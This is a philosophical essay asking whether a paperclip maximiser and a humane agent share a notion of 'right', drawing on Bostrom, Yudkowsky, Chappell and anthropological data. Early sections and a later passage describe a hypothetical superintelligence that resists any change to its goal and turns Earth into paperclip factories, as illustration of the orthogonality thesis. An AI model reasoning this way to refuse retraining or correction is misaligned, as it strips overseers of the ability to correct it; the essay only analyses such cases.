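# Could a Paperclip Maximiser and a Humane Agent Share a Notion of "Right"?

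## What is being asked, and what would count as a disagreement?

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent of great intelligence whose only final goal, the only thing it wants for its own sake, is that there be more paperclips. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence compare it with an agent that acts on human values at their best, and ask whether the two disagree about what is right or only want different things. The question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral talk means, whether any of it is true and how it bears on action. If the two disagree about what is right, at least one of them is mistaken, and an argument might show it. If they only want different things, they have no disagreement about what is right for an argument to resolve, and are left with bargaining or force.

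The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the maximiser to make the point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, to have a sole goal as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as it can. Nobody in his story intends this. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine sets about turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, for a simple reason. An agent of this kind judges each option by what the option does for the goals it has now. Becoming an agent that wants hospitals would lead to fewer paperclips, and so the maximiser declines. (Bostrom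 allows that the reasoning may not apply to human beings, who often have no top goal that anyone could identify.)

According to the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), making paperclips is a useful example of a goal because it stirs so little emotion, whereas readers would find excuses for an agent bent on curing cancer. The entry ties the example to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

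The humane agent takes its name from a distinction in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes what a friendly AI should aim at. "Human" describes what people are, and "humane" describes "that which, being human, we wish we were". Yudkowsky gets from the first to the second by extrapolation, which means working out what a mind would value if it knew more, weighed more arguments and understood itself better. In his easy case, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a friend who knows this will say that Fred really wants box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs stopping. This is a rationalisation, because Fred hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated less, he would repudiate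 the decision and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as something Fred wants in the extended sense.

A humane agent is one that acts on human values as people would hold them after learning more and reflecting well. This definition assumes that people would arrive at something definite. Yudkowsky was not certain that they would, and he had terms for cases in which an extrapolation becomes unpredictable or contradicts itself. But he was confident about paperclips. In his example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but who still would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips.

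### One hundred tonnes of iron

Suppose the two agents find 100 tonnes of iron. It is enough for the frame and fittings of a hospital that would treat 20,000 patients a year, or for about 100 million one-gram paperclips, but not for both. The agents agree on these figures and on how many deaths the hospital would prevent. The maximiser also knows that humans, when asked, call the hospital the right use of the iron. The humane agent starts building the hospital, and the maximiser starts making paperclips.

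The iron example stipulates that the maximiser and the humane agent agree about the facts. Many human quarrels over right and wrong do involve a factual dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of the death penalty, where people may differ over permitting it because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Better evidence could in principle resolve that kind of difference.

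What the two plainly do have is a clash of aims: they want things that cannot both happen. Agents can clash in this way without differing on any point of opinion. Two hospital boards with identical values might each want the same iron for a site of their own, and a second delivery would end their quarrel and leave nothing behind to discuss. (A second delivery would not placate the maximiser, which would want that iron as well. But this only makes the clash longer.)

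A disagreement about what is right would require more, because one agent would have to claim what the other denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) contrasts disagreements with "mere differences": to see people as disagreeing, it seems, one has to see them as making claims that contradict one another. If Jane thinks that eating meat is wrong and Eric thinks that it is not, then on this view their beliefs cannot both be true, any more than if they differed over the age of the Earth. Some philosophers reject this account and hold that a moral disagreement just is a clash of attitudes. If they are right, the clash over the iron is already a moral disagreement, but neither agent need have made a mistake, so the clash does not settle the opening question of whether one of them is mistaken.

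### A common subject and the possibility of error

*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell, sets two conditions for a disagreement. The parties must be talking about the same thing, and it must be possible for one of them to be wrong about it.

To disagree, two speakers must share a subject, which means that their words must have the same referent, the thing or property that a word picks out. They can share a referent while believing very different things about it. "Water" picks out H2O both for a chemist and for somebody who has never heard of hydrogen, which is why the chemist can correct the other's beliefs about water. Suppose, however, that Jane's "eating meat is wrong" reported only that Jane disapproves of it, and that Eric's denial reported only that Eric does not. Both would be speaking the truth, so they would not be contradicting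 each other. Similarly, if the maximiser's "right" picks out whatever yields the most paperclips, and the humane agent's "right" picks out whatever humane values favour, then the maximiser can truly say "it is right to make paperclips" and the humane agent can truly say "it is not right to make paperclips" without contradicting each other.

A want by itself is neither true nor false, so the maximiser makes no error in wanting paperclips. But people can be wrong about what their own values imply, and Yudkowsky's reply to Chappell depends on this. He argued that people cannot see these implications directly, just as they cannot read the result of a long calculation off its first line. In his example, Bob believes that his values forbid abortion. If Bob's reasoning was swayed by an influence from his upbringing that he himself regards as having no moral weight, he is wrong about what his values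 imply.

So the condition about error is easy to meet on its own. The maximiser could be wrong about which alloy gives the most paperclips, or even about what its own goal requires in some strange case. Such errors put it in disagreement with the humane agent only if they concern what the humane agent is talking about. The parties also cannot tell whether they disagree just by listening to each other. Yudkowsky imagines Bob and his opponent Sally admitting that they might differ as deeply as a human and a paperclip maximiser do. In that case, Bob says, they would both wrongly believe that they disagreed.

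Yudkowsky concluded that the maximiser and the humane agent use "right" to refer to different things and so do not disagree. One can accept his conditions but reject that conclusion, for example by holding that "right" refers to the same property for everyone who uses it.

His conditions presuppose cognitivism, the view that moral sentences can be true or false and that the convictions they express are beliefs about how things are. Cognitivism is compatible with all of these beliefs being false. Moral realism adds that some moral claims are true, and not merely because someone believes them. (Realists differ over how independent of human thought the moral facts have to be.) Realism by itself does not favour the hospital, because it does not specify which moral claims are true.

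The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* counts an account as naturalist if it identifies moral properties with unmysterious natural features of the world, such as a contribution to overall happiness. Both agents accept every physical fact, including how much happiness each use of the iron would bring. If rightness is contribution to happiness, the maximiser, oddly, already knows the fact that makes the hospital right. It may just not recognise that fact as a moral one, like someone who knows that a glass contains H2O but has never learned that H2O is water. More measurement would not help it do so, since no amount of empirical investigation seems sufficient to settle a moral question without some moral assumption. So the two agents may agree about the patients and the paperclips but not about what is right.

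### Whether the disagreement could be resolved

A disagreement is resolvable if some evidence or argument would change the mistaken party's mind. Neither of Yudkowsky's conditions guarantees this. For example, two historians may disagree about whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died. They are talking about the same head, and one of them is wrong, but no evidence will ever settle the question.

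Chappell made a version of the point in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. Bob might be so unreasonable that only brain surgery would change his mind, and Chappell would still call him mistaken. The harder case is a disagreement in which nobody has a defect like Bob's. Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" or "deep" if it would persist in ideal conditions. Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, spells out these conditions: nobody lacks a relevant consideration, has made a logical error, has forgotten something or has weighed the evidence with a bias, and everyone knows all this about everyone else. Davis argues that even here at least one party is wrong. But his claim requires a special sense of "mistake", and he defends it only for theories on which moral truth depends in part on human responses and practices. His argument shows at most that someone could be making a mistake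 that no argument could correct.

The iron example is closer to this harder case. The maximiser is very intelligent and has all the physical facts. If it is still wrong about what is right, the usual remedies (more data, calmer thought, checking the arithmetic) can do little to correct it, though it might have overlooked a moral argument.

### Four questions

Even if an argument convinced the maximiser that it ought to build the hospital, it might not build it. It could reply, "You are right that I ought to build it," and go on drawing wire. Whether that reply makes sense is a separate question from whether the two agents are talking about the same thing. There are at least four such questions, and discussions of the maximiser tend to run them together.

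1. Do the two agents mean the same thing by "right", in the sense that the word has one referent for both?
2. Could the maximiser know what is right?
3. Would knowing it move the maximiser to act?
4. If it knew and remained unmoved, would it be irrational?

Suppose the two agents mean different things by "right", and the maximiser's "right" is about paperclips. The maximiser can still study humans, and in time it might apply their word more accurately than any human does, much as an anthropologist can learn exactly what is taboo on an island without treating anything as taboo herself. It would then know that building the hospital is right, as the humane agent uses the word, but it would not have learned anything that counts against making paperclips.

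Suppose instead that the two agents mean the same thing by "right", and that the maximiser sincerely believes the iron ought to become paperclips. If the humane agent's belief is true, the maximiser is mistaken. Whether it could discover its mistake is a separate question, and the answer might be no, as it is with Caesar's hair.

The maximiser might also share the humane agent's notion of "right" and know which actions are right. Bostrom gives some reason to think this is possible. In so far as ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence should find them more accurately than people do. He still thought that its original motives would be up to its designers, so he did not expect knowledge of ethics to bring good motives with it. Some human examples point the same way. A deeply depressed person may see clearly that an action would secure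 something valuable and yet feel no motivation to do it. Philosophers who take such cases at face value disagree about whether the person is irrational. They could disagree in the same way about a maximiser that grants that the iron should go to the hospital and still makes its 100 million paperclips. One side would say that it has failed as a reasoner, and the other that its reasoning is in order and it simply does not care. The 2007 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* is compatible with both views, since it treats the links between moral facts, moral judgements, reasons and motives as separate claims, each of them controversial.

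Someone might also answer yes to the third question, and hold that whoever knows what is right has some motive to do it. This rules out a maximiser that accepts every claim about what is right but has no motive to act on it. But philosophers usually mean a motive that other motives can outweigh, so an agent might feel some pull towards building a hospital that treats 20,000 patients a year and still make paperclips because that pull is stronger.

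## Why did Yudkowsky conclude that the two are not disagreeing about what is right?

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky starts by asking how a brain comes to label some things as right. This is a factual question for cognitive science, and he hopes that answering it will make it easier to answer the moral question of what is right. His answer is that the label stands for an enormous computation. He expects the computations of different human beings to overlap a great deal, but he thinks that a paperclip maximiser runs an entirely different one. If "right" names the computation, the humane agent and the paperclip maximiser are not talking about the same thing, so they are not disagreeing about what is right.

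### How a planner labels its options

Other things being equal, rightness passes backwards from outcomes to the actions that bring them about. Suppose a train is heading for a child strapped to the tracks, and flipping a switch will stop it. If it is right to flip the switch, it is also right to pull a string that flips the switch, or to press a button that pulls the string. Yudkowsky recalls that even when he questioned everything else about morality, including the value of human life, it never occurred to him to question this principle. It is hard to make sense of someone who agrees that the child should live and that pressing the button will save the child, but sees no reason to press it.

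The puzzle is where rightness comes from. If someone asks why the child should live, one might answer that the child could grow up to be a useful trading partner, or that as a general rule it is better for children to live than to die. But either answer needs its own justification. If a thing can be right only because something else is already right, no chain of justification could begin.

Yudkowsky uses a simple machine for saving children to show how planning can get started. The machine searches forwards from the actions open to it and marks every situation it could reach. It also searches backwards from situations in which the child lives and marks everything that leads to them. Where the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan, which it carries out. Its designers could call the backward mark "leads to child living" or give it a nonsense name, and the program would run the same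 way. The backward marking starts from the child's survival because that is how the machine works, and no further reason is needed.

A maximiser could plan in exactly this way. Given the 100 tonnes of iron, it would start from situations with as many paperclips as possible and work back to drawing wire, then to taking the iron. The humane agent would start from patients recovering in a hospital and work back to the steel frame, then to taking the iron. Both use the same method and put the same mark on taking the iron, but they start marking from different outcomes.

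Yudkowsky denies that this makes rightness an illusion produced by the planner. He argues by analogy with arithmetic. Suppose your brain automatically tagged every group of objects with the remainder when their number is divided by five. A group of 17 would look to you just like a group of 2. If you knew no arithmetic, you might mistake this look for a physical attribute of the objects, like electric charge. But it would still be true that the 17 objects have remainder 2, and false that they have remainder 3. A claim about a property can be true or false if there is a stable way of computing the property.

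A human's computation is far larger than the machine's. It covers whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice has been done, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would sway the person if she heard them, so her present values only approximate it. Nobody can write all of it down, because it is too large and the person herself doesn't know most of it.

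The computation includes what counts as a good argument for rejecting a gut reaction, so it is not a list of gut reactions. Yudkowsky considers someone who says that interracial marriage disgusts him, and that this is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky replies that no rule requires people to obey their intuitions. The person can weigh this one against everything else he cares about, such as the fact that a marriage between consenting people hurts nobody, and reject it.

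### A function with no place for the judge

A function is a rule that takes an input and returns an output. Yudkowsky points out that one can treat "sexy" as a function of two inputs, the admirer and the person admired, so the answer changes with the admirer. Or one can fix a particular standard of sexiness and apply it to everybody, which leaves the person admired as the only input. Yudkowsky holds that "right" works in this second way, as a one-place function that applies a fixed rule to the situation, regardless of who is judging it.

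Yudkowsky's main argument is a thought experiment in which someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. Almost nobody thinks the pill would make killing right. But if "right" were a two-place function that took both an act and a judge, killing would be right whenever your drugged self was the judge. On the one-place reading, killing is still wrong, because the pill has changed you without changing the function. If you went on to kill people, something other than morality would be controlling what you do.

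Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an encyclopedia-style article that develops Yudkowsky's view, adds a version in which you know beforehand that the pill would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. The article argues that you should not reason that the pill is excellent because the murders will be all right once you have swallowed it.

The article also compares rightness with the number of apples on a table. There are six apples, although none of them has a tag that reads "6". There would still be six if you miscounted them, if nobody were looking, or if you took a pill that made you see seven. There would also be six if evolution had given people brains that computed something other than number, but people would then be asking a different question about the apples. Arbital proposes that rightness is like this, though much more complicated,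 in that we can be wrong about it and learn more about it but can't change it by changing ourselves.

The comparison is meant to replace the view that rightness is an irreducible tag attached to events. Arbital gives several reasons to reject it. No such tags exist, and a brain could not detect them if they did. It is hard to see how humans could have evolved to care about them, or why anyone should. It also seems absurd that someone could make murder good by swapping the tags.

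I think these points count somewhat against the tags, but they don't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion about the maximiser. One could agree that rightness is an ordinary, computable property and still hold that "right" refers to the same property whoever uses the word. To separate the maximiser's "right" from ours, Yudkowsky needs the further claim that each speaker's own mind determines which function the word names.

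### The two functions applied to the iron

Suppose the humane agent's word "right" refers to the rightness function, and the maximiser uses the same sound for the number of paperclips. With two possible uses for the iron and two meanings of "right", there are four results to work out.

| | Iron becomes a hospital | Iron becomes paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| **Rightness** | Right | Not right |
| **Paperclip count** | 0 | About 100 million |

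Both agents can accept all four entries. When the maximiser says it is "right" to make paperclips, it is reporting the bottom row, and when the humane agent denies this, it is reporting the top row, so their claims don't conflict. Arbital uses the word "clippy" for what the maximiser pursues. The maximiser does what is clippy and the humane agent does what is right, but they don't disagree about which actions are clippy or which are right.

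In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky argued that two agents can't disagree about which procedure should direct their actions unless they already mean the same thing by "should". On this view, the humane agent and the maximiser can't disagree about which row *should* decide what happens to the iron. If the humane agent asks, "should" belongs to the top row, and the answer is that rightness should decide. If the maximiser asks, "should" belongs to the bottom row, and the answer is paperclips. Neither answer adds anything to the table. His example was a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser, which do different things without disagreeing about anything. He thought there was no "should" independent of every particular standard for them to dispute.

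His argument is most open to attack here. Someone who thinks the agents do disagree will want to add a third row to the table, for what there is most reason to do with the iron, and will say that the agents give conflicting answers for that row. The table shows that the agents have nothing left to dispute if there is no such row, but it can't show that there isn't one.

### The Pebblesorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a parable Yudkowsky published in 2008, describes a species whose great passion is sorting pebbles into correct heaps. The Pebblesorters can't explain what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps were small, with 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more like it. Educated opinion slowly turned against these heaps, and the Pebblesorters scattered them all. Later, two countries went to war over heaps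 of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles, although the Pebblesorters can't see this. Biko's heap was incorrect because 91 is 7 times 13, and the philosopher's display was a good argument because 1,957 is 19 times 103. The Pebblesorters have real disagreements and make real progress because they are all talking about the same thing, even though none of them can define it. The cynics among them, the Heap Relativists, are therefore wrong to claim that opinion about heaps has only drifted and never improved.

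Human beings can know which heaps are correct and still feel no urge to build one. A gardener who leaves eight pebbles in a pile has not made a mistake about prime numbers, and she isn't disputing anything that a Pebblesorter believes. In the same way, the maximiser can know what human morality favours and have no urge to do it, without disputing anything that humans believe about morality. Yudkowsky used the term "h-right" to describe, from the outside, what the human function favours. He expected that aliens would probably not care about what is h-right. But he didn't think that being human makes it right, and he rejected any general principle that people should do what evolution programmed them to do.

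A superintelligent machine built to make heaps of 91 pebbles could factorise 91 instantly and carry on building, since its goal has nothing to do with primes. Most of the Pebblesorters miss this, so they see no danger in the artificial intelligence they are about to build. They think a superintelligent machine would see that a heap of 8 is incorrect, and that if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would have grown clever enough to notice the error and rewrite its own goal. One commenter on the parable partly agreed with them, pointing out that a superintelligence told to make "correct" heaps would easily work out that the Pebblesorters meant primes. That is true, but Biko's machine would have been told to make heaps of 91, not "correct" heaps.

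The parable assumes a good deal if it is read as an argument about human morality. Readers readily grant that heap-correctness is only what the Pebblesorters happen to care about, but a moral realist will say that rightness is more than what humans happen to care about. Yudkowsky also gives every Pebblesorter the same simple, precise standard, primality, and humans may not share anything so definite.

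### Bob, Sally and Richard Chappell

Chappell objected that Yudkowsky's theory eliminates disagreements that plainly exist. When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, they contradict each other. But on Yudkowsky's account, Chappell argued, Bob's claim is true if and only if Bob's own moral norms prohibit abortion. If they do, Sally has nothing to deny, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky had not analysed morality.

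In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky replied that nobody is entitled to suppose this so quickly, since Bob cannot see directly what his own values imply. He compared Bob's morality to a short program with a very long output, such as a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with six states and two symbols that writes more than 10<sup>1439</sup> ones before it stops. Bob might be swayed by his upbringing, or falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. He might have picked up a bad general rule about who counts as a person because he was confused about consciousness. Or he might have adopted rules because he thinks God's word settles moral truth, and would drop them if he stopped thinking so.

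In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Sally says that most humans would come to agree with her if they knew the facts she knows and had heard the same arguments, so her claim is not just about Bob's psychology. Bob believes the same about his own view. They presume that they share a moral frame of reference, Yudkowsky's term for whatever determines what a speaker's "right" refers to. If their frames are close enough to give the same answer about abortion, even if they don't match perfectly, Bob and Sally are arguing about the same question, and at least one of them is wrong.

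This is a good answer for most real arguments, but it doesn't cover the case Chappell meant. He confirmed in the comments that he was imagining a Bob whose morality really prohibits abortion and a Sally whose morality really allows it. On Yudkowsky's account, these two only believe that they disagree. A table like the one for the iron could have Bob's function on one row and Sally's on the other, and both could accept every entry. Chappell found this hard to believe. He took it as a datum that the two could disagree even then, and denying a datum counts against a theory even if the datum is open to doubt.

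Chappell also offered a different account of why Bob and Sally expect to persuade each other. He said this was no accident, because the concept of morality involves "shared standards common to all fully reasonable agents". Both are aiming at those standards, and either may miss. This would supply the missing third row in the table for the iron. The maximiser and the humane agent would then have a common subject, provided the maximiser was aiming at those standards when it said "right".

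A commenter named Carl asked what "fully reasonable" could mean when applied to a pencil maximiser with a superhuman understanding of human ethics. If Chappell calls it unreasonable only because it doesn't share his moral starting points, he has moved the problem from "right" to "reasonable" without solving it. Chappell answered that he took reasonableness as basic rather than defining it, and hypothesised that it brings certain moral norms with it, probably not his own. He added that Carl's talk of "superhuman understanding" already relied on a standard of good thinking. An agent could be perfectly consistent, update its beliefs by the rules of probability and choose efficient means to its ends, yet still start from absurd assumptions, such as that the future will be unlike the past. Chappell thought it simply a fact that such an agent is unreasonable.

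Chappell seems to be right that good thinking takes more than consistency and efficiency, but it is much harder to show that the maximiser is unreasonable. An agent that expects the future to be unlike the past will keep making bad predictions, and would probably be hopeless at manufacturing paperclips, but the maximiser with the iron predicts everything correctly. To call the maximiser unreasonable, Chappell needs norms of reason that apply to final goals as well as to beliefs, and he assumes such norms in his reply to Carl without arguing for them. Yudkowsky also has unargued starting points. In *The Meaning of Right* he says that nobody can reason their way back past Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations), basic logic or morality to some neutral position. Chappell thinks that a mind without the moral starting points is missing something about a subject it shares with everyone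 else, while Yudkowsky thinks that it is thinking about a different subject.

### Is it relativism?

Yudkowsky denied that he was a moral relativist, though his theory can sound relativist because he gives humans one function and the maximiser another. Relativists hold, roughly, that whether a moral claim is true depends on the standards of a person or a culture.

On one common understanding of relativism, Yudkowsky is not a relativist. Suppose Sally's word "right" names the function it names today, even when she judges other cases, such as herself after taking a pill that makes her want to kill, or a society in which everyone approves of slavery. Her wishes and other people's opinions don't change the answer, so she can't truly say that killing would be right if she wanted to kill, or that slavery was right while people approved of it. Yudkowsky uses the abolition of slavery as his standard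 example of moral progress, and he says that earlier people who enslaved their defeated enemies made a moral error. He says much the same about fairness. If three people find a pie and one of them is a psychopath who insists on having all of it, a fair division is still a third each.

Sally's "right" refers to that function and not the paperclip count because of facts about Sally's mind. According to Arbital, "right" refers, for each person at each moment, to the result of extrapolating that person's mind as it actually is. So the speaker's mind determines what she is talking about when she calls an act right, but it plays no part in making the act right. Similarly, English speakers determine what "water" refers to, but a sentence about water is not about English speakers.

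Suppose you took a pill that made you want to kill people, and you then killed someone. You would be doing wrong, as you use the word today. What you would mean by "right" after taking the pill depends on how it changed you. If it only gave you an urge that you would reject on reflection, "right" would still refer to the same thing, and you would be mistaken to call killing "right". If it changed what you would value however long you reflected, you would mean something slightly different by "right", and "killing is right" could be true in that new sense.

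The maximiser could likewise refuse a pill that made it love hospitals, and explain that hospitals would not become "right" just because it had come to want them. It could also adapt Yudkowsky's reply to the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore argued that, whatever natural property someone identifies with goodness, it remains an open question whether things with that property are good. Yudkowsky answered that "right" and "that big function" are two labels for the same computation, so asking why happiness is good is rather like asking why 4 equals 4. The question seems real because nobody can see the whole computation written out. A maximiser that asked why paperclips are "good" would be asking an equally trivial question about its own function.

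The two positions are alike, but that doesn't make them equally good. The hospital is better than the paperclips by the only standard humans mean by "better", and there is no neutral scale on which the two sets of values are equal. A commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* came close to saying that neither is better. He thought his own values were the best he had found, but recognised that he would believe the same of different values if he held them. Yudkowsky replied that the commenter would instead believe his new values were "frooter", a made-up word for whatever those values favoured. He would be correct, but "frooter" doesn't mean "better".

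This answers the charge that anything goes, because Sally can be wrong about nearly any particular moral question. But on this theory, the final result of extrapolating her own values can't be wrong, because that result is what her word "right" refers to. Chappell thought this kind of infallibility implausible. It seems to make sense to ask whether even a fully informed and reflective human might have bad values, but Yudkowsky has to say that when such a person asks this about her own values, the answer is guaranteed to be no.

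He does address the most extreme form of that doubt. When he was younger, he believed that he might know nothing at all about morality. He later wished he had asked how, in that case, he knew that morality was not "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". He must already have known something about morality to reject that rule. Arbital similarly argues that however confused people may be about what is good, they are not so confused that the whole answer could be to make as many paperclips as possible. That seems correct, but it only rules out being wrong about everything, not a mistake that every human would keep making after any amount of reflection.

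Much of ordinary morality survives on Yudkowsky's account. Moral claims can be true, everybody can be wrong at once, and people can learn and go on having the same moral arguments as before. He adds that values extrapolate only so far as they are coherent. If Sally is pulled in several directions and never settles, it is unclear what her "right" would refer to. He says he cannot restore a morality with a source outside humanity, or one that would persuade every possible mind. There are too many possible minds for any argument to persuade them all, and he thinks a paperclip maximiser is not the kind of mind that a moral argument moves.

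### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky returned to the parable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. According to *iabied misc discussion thread*, a LessWrong discussion, the fifth chapter opens with intelligent aliens who care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests. Yudkowsky and Soares then say that most alien species, if they could have things as they liked, probably would not fill their homes with large prime numbers of stones, because there are many other ways to be. They think this is as easy to predict as your next lottery ticket losing. They draw a parallel with powerful artificial intelligences made by anything like current methods.

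This is a prediction about what other minds will want. It doesn't depend on what "right" refers to, and Yudkowsky and Soares can make it without the one-place function. A realist like Chappell could accept the prediction and add that those minds would be wrong.

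## Do human beings share a notion of "right" with one another?

Yudkowsky's theory gives each speaker her own function, so it doesn't guarantee that any two people mean the same thing by "right". In *The Meaning of Right* he says only that there is "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence" between neurologically intact humans, and he doubts that any present human disagreement is unresolvable. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* goes further and warns against telling another person that the two of you have nothing to argue about and are merely different optimisation processes. Yudkowsky would reserve that claim for paperclip maximisers, so he needs a reason to treat nearly all human beings differently from them.

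### One species, one design

His main reason is biological. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, published in June 2008, argues that all members of a sexually reproducing species must have much the same complex adaptations. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together. If it needs six, and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one individual in a million (0.1<sup>6</sup>) will have the full set, so the adaptation helps almost nobody and selection does little to spread its parts. Instead, one gene becomes nearly universal, and only then does a second gene that depends on it give much advantage. By the time an adaptation has dozens of parts, everybody has some version of it. Birds of the same species may differ slightly in the smoothness of their feathers, but they all have wings. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes, since neither sex can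 drive the other to extinction.

The same reasoning applies to brains. Yudkowsky cites Donald E. Brown's list of human universals, which contains traits so common that anthropologists don't bother to report them, such as telling stories, making promises and becoming sexually jealous.

This makes it likely that people share the machinery of moral judgement, including whatever lets them feel pity or resent a cheat. But two people with the same machinery can still reach different verdicts. Nearly everyone can feel pity, for example, but people differ in how much they feel and for whom. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) describes a related objection from *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, a contested book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment,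 but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

Yudkowsky also told a commenter that his principle doesn't hold for ideas and artefacts, because people can change many parts of a design at once. This is a large concession where morality is concerned, since much of what people think about right and wrong comes from upbringing, religion and argument.

Another commenter thought that whatever all humans have in common must be irrelevant to their moral disputes, because no human could hold a moral stance that was contrary to human nature. Yudkowsky can answer that people often hold views they would reject if they had more facts and better arguments. But this answer works only if the shared machinery would lead people from different starting points to the same conclusions, and the argument about genes doesn't show that it would.

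### The psychopath's pill

Psychopaths are the obvious test, because they are human but seem not to care about other people. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky says that a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with you if, fully informed, he would decide to take a pill that made him a non-psychopath. Yudkowsky adds that he would take such a pill if he learned that neurological damage had impaired his own ability to care about others. He concedes that some psychopaths might refuse the pill no matter what anyone told them.

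On this test, a psychopath who would refuse the pill after learning everything relevant is outside the frame, along with the maximiser, so being human does not by itself put someone inside it.

It also matters why someone would take the pill. *The Meaning of Right* suggests that one might persuade a psychopath to take it by showing him that it would make him happier. Taking it for that reason would show only that he wants to be happy. He might never have cared about fairness or other people's suffering. Even the maximiser would take a pill that made it humane if somebody offered it enough paperclips. So the test works only if the psychopath takes the pill because he already has, somewhere in his values, a reason to care about others.

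Several commenters asked about pills that work in the other direction. One thought that many people would choose to become psychopaths, at least if the social consequences were minimal. Another, who said that his highest goal was his own happiness, wanted to say that he would be miserable as a psychopath, but the example rules that out. He concluded that the psychopath would no longer be him, and that he didn't know whether he cared if that person was happy. A third asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay person that, if fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation. Yudkowsky's test does not require that answer, because it depends on what that person would choose. But the question does reveal a problem with the phrase "neurologically intact". If people count as intact only when their values match everyone else's, then intact people agree by definition.

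### How much overlap is enough?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue about abortion, Bob is content if his meaning and Sally's are similar "up to the third decimal place". Sally agrees to treat it as one question until someone proves otherwise.

Suppose Ann and Ben must each judge ten plans for saving lives. Some of the plans would also kill bystanders, for instance by diverting a flood from a town onto a farm. Ann scores a plan by the number of people it saves minus the number it kills. Ben thinks killing is worse than failing to save, so he subtracts five for each person killed. Each approves of a plan if they score it above zero.

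| Plans | Saved by each | Killed by each | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six plans | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Two plans | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| One plan | 10 | 20 | −10 | −90 |
| One plan | 60 | 20 | 40 | −40 |

Ann and Ben agree about nine plans out of ten. They disagree only when a plan saves more than one but no more than five people for each person it kills. If Ben subtracted 1.001 for each death instead of 5, they would hardly ever disagree, but a plan that saved 10,005 people and killed 10,000 would still score 5 for Ann and −5 for Ben. The maximiser would give all ten plans a score of zero, assuming none of them affects the supply of paperclips.

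Now suppose that Ann and Ben have heard every argument and that these are their final values. Like Chappell's Bob and Sally, they would then, on Yudkowsky's account, mistakenly believe that they disagree about the last plan in the table. If further reflection would have brought them to the same verdict, at least one of them would be mistaken now, and they would really disagree. So on Yudkowsky's account, people can disagree about a moral question only if their final values would give the same answer to it. Where their final values would give different answers, Ann and Ben stand to each other as the humane agent stands to the maximiser, but only on that question.

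On this account, the overlap is enough if it settles the question at hand in the same way. But this doesn't give a boundary with all of humanity on one side. One could add a tiny weight for paperclips to Ben's function and increase it step by step until nothing else counted. He would drop out of the shared frame on one question after another, and no single step would turn him into a paperclip maximiser.

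A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* saw what was at stake and asked about the Nazis. The commenter wanted to say one of two things about them. Either they had the same function as everyone else and were mistaken about what it implied, or they had a different function and it was a worse one. Yudkowsky can say the first. He can also say that what the Nazis did was wrong, whatever their function was, since that is what his word "wrong" means. But if their final values really did endorse it, he can't say that they had made a moral mistake. (As the commenter noted, the Nazis held many false beliefs about Jews, so it is debatable what they would have valued without them.)

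### What the anthropological record can show

How far people's final values overlap is an empirical question, but nobody can observe those values, only the norms people hold now. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's possessions. They found 962 such judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

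This agreement is impressive, and it is evidence against the idea that human moralities vary without limit. But it doesn't show how each society ranks the seven when they conflict. Ann and Ben both think it is good to save lives and bad to kill, so a study of this design would record them as agreeing completely. The records are also incomplete. If nobody in a society wrote down a view about bravery, that society isn't counted as agreeing or disagreeing about it.

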